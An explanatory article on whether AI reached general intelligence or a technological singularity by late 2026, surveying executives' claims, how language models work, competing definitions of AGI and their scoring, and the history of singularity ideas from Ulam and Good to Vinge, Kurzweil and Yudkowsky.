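# Whether AI is approaching general intelligence or a technological singularity, and what those terms mean

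## The question and the basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and which humans set the level. The technological singularity is a looser term. Some writers use it to mean accelerating technological change, others a point past which nobody can predict events, and others an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins when AI systems design better AI systems. In the autumn of 2026, several people who build AI systems, or sell the chips for them, said that AGI or the singularity had arrived.

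OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both remarks, along with the doubts of Australian researchers. On 22 November Elon Musk welcomed the world to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes his full reply.

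Many people took positions in between. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) "is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* treats his remark as one executive's assessment, not proof. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, according to jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by. The dispute is therefore partly about what the terms mean. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

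### How current models work

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, or software built around them. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

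Developers set a model's parameters by training, and in the first stage the model learns to predict text. For example, the training text might include the sentence "The patient's fever had risen, so the nurse took away the extra blanket." The training program shows the model everything up to the last word and checks what probability, *p*, the model gave to "blanket". The error is −ln *p*, so a model that gave the word a probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Learning grammar alone doesn't reduce the error very far. To predict "blanket" well, a model needs something that works like knowledge of fevers and blankets, which is why training a model to predict text can produce abilities that nobody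 trained for directly.

A model fresh from this stage is good at continuing text, but that doesn't make it useful. Given a question, it may add three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, and an important part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt is scored by a person, by a second model that imitates people's ratings, or by an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The training program then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model now learns from results as well as examples, and it can find methods that were absent from its training text. Automatic checks are easy to find in mathematics and programming but hard to find in work such as managing a team, which is probably one reason progress has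 been so uneven across fields.

An agent is a model running in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file, clicking a button or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer this way.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb for training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running a model also uses compute, and the amount is growing because many models now write out long intermediate working before they answer.

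To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every test also needs a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness can change the score greatly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. AGI Society reports that the model Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state from one request to the next.

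### Narrow, general, weak and strong

For most of its history, AI research got its best results from systems that did one thing, known as narrow AI. IBM lists chess, medical diagnostics, forecasting and driving as examples. Each of these tasks takes considerable intelligence in a human, but the programs that solve them can't work outside their own domains. A chess program can't plan a holiday, for example. The "general" in AGI distinguishes it from narrow AI.

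In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser treats the breadth of a system's abilities and its level of performance as two independent dimensions, though they are easy to confuse. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but extremely narrow, and the first large language models, which could attempt a poem, a recipe or a translation but did most of it badly. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a framework for classifying AI systems, also separates breadth from level.

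Much of the disagreement over whether AGI exists comes from people caring about different dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts breadth first. He told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", and he had already argued in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig that AGI was here. He reasons that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters it can take on an open-ended set of tasks. People can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics, but he holds that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated in a language model. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, requires both breadth and level. He told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

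These two could agree on all the facts. A system can be broad and very strong on average, yet still have specific weaknesses. According to Outlook India's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, current models solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but make basic errors in projects with many steps. Whether such a system counts as generally intelligent depends on how many weaknesses the definition allows, and it has to allow some because people have them too.

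### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about the arms race that new technologies might set off. Its definition is practical and, for its time, quite demanding. It covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud added that these systems need not be conscious.

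Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) and takes credit only for spreading the phrase. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years after Legg's suggestion. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but IBM and most scholarly citations date it to 2007.

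Goertzel was never fully happy with the name "artificial general intelligence". He wrote that no real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means. He did like that the name recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He saw generality as a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with the later habit of asking for the date AGI arrived.

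### Three meanings of "closer"

People who think AGI has not arrived often say that it is getting closer, which can mean three things. They may mean that AI now has more of the necessary abilities, that fewer years remain until AGI arrives, or that the present method can produce AGI if researchers continue with it.

Suppose a researcher lists ten abilities that a system needs to count as AGI. The best system has six of them in January and eight by December. But suppose work on the last two (say, retaining what it learns from experience and handling unfamiliar objects) has gone so badly that the researcher moves the expected date of AGI from 2032 to 2045. AGI is then closer in capability but further away in expected time. It may also turn out that no amount of the present kind of training will ever produce the last two abilities, in which case the method was the wrong one for reaching all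 ten, even though the progress from six to eight was real.

The other combinations are possible too. If neural networks (the family of methods behind language models) prove sufficient for AGI, then the people who trained tiny ones in the 1980s were already on the right path, even though their networks could do very little and AGI was still decades away. And if some quite different method produces AGI in 2035, the world will be closer to AGI in time in 2030 than in 2029, even if language models don't improve during that year.

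Within about ten days around the release of Astra, three leaders of OpenAI gave different answers about how close the company was to AGI, and they were not all answering the same question. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site about why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, collects their statements. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Brockman welcomed his listeners to the AGI era. Altman's answer is about time, while Chen's sounds like a measure of capability, although a percentage requires an agreed list of abilities and some way to weight them. Chen's figure also gives no date, since the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%.

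Forecasts also concern whether AGI is getting closer in time. Inc. Russia reports that in late November 2026 Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, after researchers had obtained a run of scientific results with AI. The revision means that he expects AGI at an earlier date than before, which the passage of time alone would not show.

A critic can accept all the recent progress in AI and still doubt that the present approach is the right path to AGI. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the gains of the last couple of years came from the harness, with its loops, conditionals and code interpreters, rather than from larger models and more data. If so, systems have become more capable, but this is weak evidence that scale alone leads to AGI. A defender of the present approach can reply that harnesses are now part of it, and that nobody has to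 reach AGI with a bare model. The disagreement depends on what "the present approach" includes, which people rarely specify.

### Why AGI and the singularity are separate claims

AGI describes what a system can do, while the singularity, in each of its meanings, describes what happens to the course of technology. Either could happen without the other, though news reports tend to treat them as the same thing.

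AGI could exist without a singularity. A system that does any desk job as well as a competent professional, and costs as much to run as the professional's salary, would satisfy many definitions of AGI, but its effect on the world would be roughly that of some extra workers. Even a cheap system would be slowed by things that thinking cannot speed up. Inc. Russia cites experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, whose duration AI cannot shorten, and the growing number of results that scientists have to check and interpret.

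Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* gives a serious reason to expect general intelligence to lead to a singularity, although the definitions don't require it. A machine with human abilities does not tire, has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and can be copied without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. The paper concludes that reproducing human intelligence probably means surpassing it. A singularity is a further step, which may follow once human-level systems work as engineers on their own improvement. The argument makes this link likely if copies are cheap to make and if research is limited more by a shortage of minds than of equipment.

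A singularity without AGI is the less familiar case. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in a passage that jefftk quotes. Good began with a machine that far surpasses any human in *all* intellectual activities, and reasoned that it could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. That step requires only the ability to design machines. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at law, cookery and conversation could in principle start the same process, and by most definitions it would not be AGI. AI research may itself need broad ability, for instance to judge which problems are worth a year of effort. That makes the narrow route less probable, and it is more a logical possibility than something forecasters predict. Outlook India notes that AI systems help to write code and run experiments, but none has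 developed its successor on its own.

The two claims differ more when "singularity" means only accelerating change. Altman said in December 2026 that AI progress had sped up during the year and would speed up again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Someone could agree with him and still deny that any existing system is AGI, a term Altman had recently called an "irrelevant marketing term". The acceleration need not come from AI, either. Gubrud expected that machines able to build objects molecule by molecule might bring change at an unprecedented pace, although he kept the word "singularity" for what might happen after AI began to improve itself.

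## What "artificial general intelligence" means

Goertzel and Pennachin's book named AGI and defined it as systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes that passage before setting out Google DeepMind's much more detailed approach. Most later definitions drop part of the book's wording and add a comparison with people.

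Definitions of AGI that compare AI with people leave much unspecified. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant by "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". Ability also comes in degrees, so a definition has to say where AGI begins. Two of the best-known definitions give a way to measure intelligence but no point on the scale at which a system becomes AGI.

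### Performance in every possible environment

The most mathematical definition is the one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published as *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent, which can be anything that acts, exchanging signals with an environment. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Chess fits this pattern, and so do finding a way through a maze and trading shares. The agent's universal intelligence is

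Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks each action from everything it has seen so far.
- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with a limit on the total reward so that the sums stay finite.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
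- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

If the shortest program for one game is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 20 bits, their weights are 1/1,024 and about one in a million, so a given reward in the simpler game counts 1,024 times as much. Some weighting is unavoidable because, as Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), no average can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Favouring simple environments also builds in Occam's razor, since an agent does well if it expects simple explanations to hold. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives this as the purpose of the weighting.

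Nobody can calculate this score, even with faster computers. To find K(μ), a researcher would have to run every program shorter than the best one found so far and see whether it produces the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow (the halting problem). The researcher can therefore find a short program but can't, in general, prove that no shorter one exists. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing K with the Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that are quick to compute than to those that are short to describe. Legg and Hutter had a similar idea, a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

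A second difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter count as a strength of the measure. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

The definition sets no threshold for general intelligence. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, and all other agents score lower. The formula doesn't include human performance, so it can't be used to determine when a machine has reached human level. It does capture the idea that a general agent must cope with environments it wasn't built for, which it can only do by learning as it goes.

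### Skill and what it cost to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Roughly, this is the skill gained per unit of experience and prior knowledge. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure. Aguilera Briones classifies Chollet's definition separately from those that measure performance, even where both use the phrase "human-level", because a system can do well by one definition and badly by the other.

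Two programs might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after fifty hands and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The comparison would be unfair if the first program's developers had secretly built in a strategy guide. Developers can increase a program's skill through either prior knowledge or practice, so the definition has to account for both.

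This definition is awkward for people who judge AI by its usefulness, because a system could do every job in the economy and still rank below a child if it had needed vastly more practice. The definition is also hard to apply directly to language models, because a model trained on trillions of tokens has an enormous amount of prior knowledge and there is no agreed way to measure it. Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid part of this problem by using tasks for which that training should give little help. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the definition gives a scale without a fixed point at which AGI begins, although the efficiency of human learners is an obvious threshold.

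### Doing people's work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", regardless of how those systems acquired their skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar but looser definition. It requires only human-level performance, and it emphasises measurable tasks rather than a system's ability to pursue goals by itself.

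Applying the phrase "most economically valuable work" requires a list of work and a way to weight it, perhaps by wages or hours. These choices affect whether AGI needs a body. Nursing, building and farming are all economically valuable, so a system confined to a computer could qualify only if desk work makes up more than half of the total.

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter term, "high-level machine intelligence". According to Aguilera Briones, it means unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The charter's definition requires only "most" and has no price condition, so a machine that did an accountant's job perfectly at ten times the salary could count toward it but would fail the survey's definition. Forecasts also vary surprisingly with the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in one survey the median date was 2047 for high-level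 machine intelligence but 2116 for full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

One argument for an economic definition is that most people want to know about work, and employers already know how to judge it. Others object that economic value is a poor sign of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The paper reserves the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people.

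### AGI by degrees

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" compared with people on a given task (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance, so the same system can be general at a low standard and narrow at a high one.

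*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out five levels of performance. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is Virtuoso but narrow. The systems of about 2024 were general but only Emerging. According to Aguilera Briones, Competent AGI best matches what people had previously meant by AGI.

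"Skilled adults" is a demanding comparison. For drawing, it means people who can draw, which the average person can't do very well. A general system must also be able to learn new skills, which the framework counts as one of the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical abilities increase a system's generality in the framework but are not required for it.

The grid has five grades of performance above the bottom row but only two of generality, narrow and general. A system that was expert in law, medicine and programming but useless at everything else would be hard to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split and propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. The grid also doesn't list the tasks, so people who accept its thresholds can still disagree about whether a system does "most" of them.

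### Testing AI as psychologists test people

Hendrycks and colleagues supply a list of tasks. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. They define AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They score this comparison as a percentage, with AGI at 100%.

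Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory from a century of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together across people. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, which suggests that both tests depend on a common ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of the ten abilities a maximum of 10 points and broke it into smaller skills with sample questions.

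| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

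An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, and some later work uses that number.

The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. The sample tasks are easy for people, such as describing the main conflict in a film that the user showed the system last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to amnesia, because the system has to relearn its context in every interaction. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long text to work from or letting it search a store of documents. The paper calls these methods "capability contortions" and argues that they hide the weakness without removing it, especially in work that builds up over days or weeks. It suggests using a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

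Several of the scoring choices are debatable, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The abilities are weighted equally, so speed counts as much as reasoning. Within the abilities, planning is worth one point and recognising speech is worth four, although planning matters more in a job such as management. The list also omits part of the theory of human intelligence on which it is based. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in the original model, including touch, smell and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or motors.

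The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, used the same scores. Nobody appears to have published a full set for a 2026 model. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 system and isn't enough to judge GPT-6 Astra.

### How to combine ten scores

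A total score lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The two means differ in whether they treat the missing ability as a gap in an otherwise excellent system or as a fault that stops the whole system from working.

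Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn about exactly this case. A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would still be severely limited, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the calculation. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the rest. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

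AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When *p* is 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives low scores somewhat more influence. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence. Fourati calculates the result across the whole range of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average.

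For GPT-5, the curve falls from 58% when *p* is 1 to 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and practically 0% at −0.5 and −1. Straight lines joining these five points have an average height of 23.75%, which rounds to Fourati's published 24%. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% by the same method.

GPT-5's scores include a zero, which would ordinarily make their geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. The published result is consistent with a replacement value of one millionth, on a scale where full marks are 1. A value of one thousandth would give about 31%, so the coherence score depends partly on the replacement value chosen and not only on GPT-5's performance.

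The coherence score is also very sensitive to the lowest individual score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average rises by only three points, but its coherence score works out to about 55%, up from 24%. That jump is reasonable if memory is holding everything else back, but otherwise the measure would greatly exaggerate a modest improvement.

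Another objection comes from applying Fourati's measure to people. The system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets about 38%. A blind person with full marks in everything else would do no better, yet few people would say that blindness takes away most of someone's general intelligence. Lacking some abilities severely impairs a mind and lacking others doesn't, but the formula treats all ten alike. Fourati's case is much stronger for memory than for, say, musical judgement.

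Fourati offers some outside support for the 24% score, noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and need not match. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. That score isn't comparable to GPT-5's 24%, because the 17 benchmarks include no test of lasting memory, and Fourati warns that a combined score reflects only the abilities that went into it.

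### A profile without a total

DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids the problem by not calculating a total. Burnell, Legg and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

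To evaluate a system, researchers first test it on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions whose answers can't have been in its training text. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty and present the ten results as a profile.

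A system that falls below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all of them can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence, though they don't say at which of these levels AGI begins.

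Even the median is a demanding standard when it applies to all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, though, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, the share would rise to about one in eleven. Most people would therefore fail a test that this framework treats as a sign of broadly human ability. The test may still be fair, since people specialise and can ask each other for help.

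Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They want to test the whole system, including any tools its developers built in, and they don't mind how its memory works as long as it keeps track of information over time. A model that kept a good notebook might do well on their memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notebook another contortion. One problem with DeepMind's approach is that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching instead of memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore say that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

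The paper contains no scores for real models. Its three example profiles are of hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests didn't exist when it came out. In the accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing. They offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these faculties.

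### What each definition requires

Aguilera Briones examined whether several kinds of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition that measured performance on such tasks supported it. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions and DeepMind's levels did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement among definitions but doesn't test the latest models.

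Learning after training is the most common requirement. It appears in the 2007 book and in both of DeepMind's frameworks, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Far fewer definitions require an economic effect. Even the economic definitions are based on what a system could do, not on whether employers have used it.

| Definition | Learning after training | Physical skill | Autonomy | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
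| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, in practice, because the agent meets unfamiliar environments | No | Yes, in that the agent chooses every action | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Yes, this is what it measures | No | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated, though many jobs need it | Depends on how much valuable work is physical | Yes | Ability to do valuable work, but not actual use |
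| High-level machine intelligence | Not stated, though many tasks need it | Yes, since it covers every task | Yes, machines must be unaided | Must be cheaper than human workers |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Yes, as one of the tasks | No, but it adds to generality | No, graded separately | No |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, through memory storage | No | No | No |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Yes | Motor control is on the list, but touch and smell are not covered in detail | Not a separate requirement | No |

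## What "technological singularity" means

Definitions of the technological singularity differ on whether it is a trend, an event or a limit on what people can foresee, a more basic difference than the one among definitions of AGI, which is over how capable a machine must be. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen versions, left the seventeenth to his readers, and concluded that people use the term to show, or hide, their own ignorance. His oldest example dates from 1847, more than a century before the word itself was used, when an editor named R. Thornton worried that mechanical calculators might one day find a way to fix their own defects.

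### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958) after the death of his friend, a mathematician who helped found computer science. In it, he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster changes in technology and in how people live. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence, with no date and no mention of intelligent machines. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words, and even the word "singularity" may be Ulam's.

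I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity, the intelligence explosion, without using the word "singularity". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought somebody would probably build it within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. The entry also quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Both men expected a situation that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann thought very advanced technology in general would cause it, while Vinge thought the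 cause would be the creation of something smarter than people.

Vinge (1993) set out his best-known version of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, people might link themselves so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected the new minds to speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Without them, he thought, there would be only a glut of technology that society never properly absorbed.

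He also described what people would see if he was wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall around then, mainly because of heat, but chips kept gaining computing power in other ways. The leveling off he described therefore didn't happen, but that is far from proof that the rest of his forecast is right.

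Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he predicted it for 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected machines to match people by the end of the 2020s, so his singularity comes about fifteen years after something like AGI, while Vinge's comes almost immediately after the first superhuman mind. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, so only those who declined would be unable to keep up.

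### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, sorted these ideas into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely |
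| Event horizon (Vinge) | Human minds have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which creates a positive feedback loop | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so superintelligence arrives very quickly |

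The three core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thought that they support each other, but the strong claims conflict. If technology follows smooth curves through the whole century, forecasters can make definite predictions about 2099, which the event horizon rules out. An intelligence explosion would also break the curves, because research would run at the speed of electronics instead of human thought. The explosion and the event horizon are also somewhat in tension, since "superintelligence arrives very quickly" is itself a prediction about what minds smarter than ours will do.

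Kurzweil's forecasts face this conflict. He expected the Singularity in 2045, yet he also predicted that by 2099 machine intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He defends such forecasts by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict the pressure of the whole gas very reliably, and the overall trend in technology may likewise be predictable when no single project is. This is a good reply to people who think inventions are too chaotic to forecast. It is weaker against the other two schools, because the gas laws work only while the molecules behave as before, and replacing human researchers with machines would be like changing the molecules.

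### How much a limit to prediction rules out

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of Vinge's claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who couldn't foresee its moves could still have predicted quite confidently that it would beat him.

One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* made the related argument that even if people are like ants beside such minds, they may still be able to draw a few simple conclusions about how those minds will behave, perhaps by reasoning from natural selection. Kurzweil thought much the same. He liked comparing the singularity to a black hole partly because physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one.

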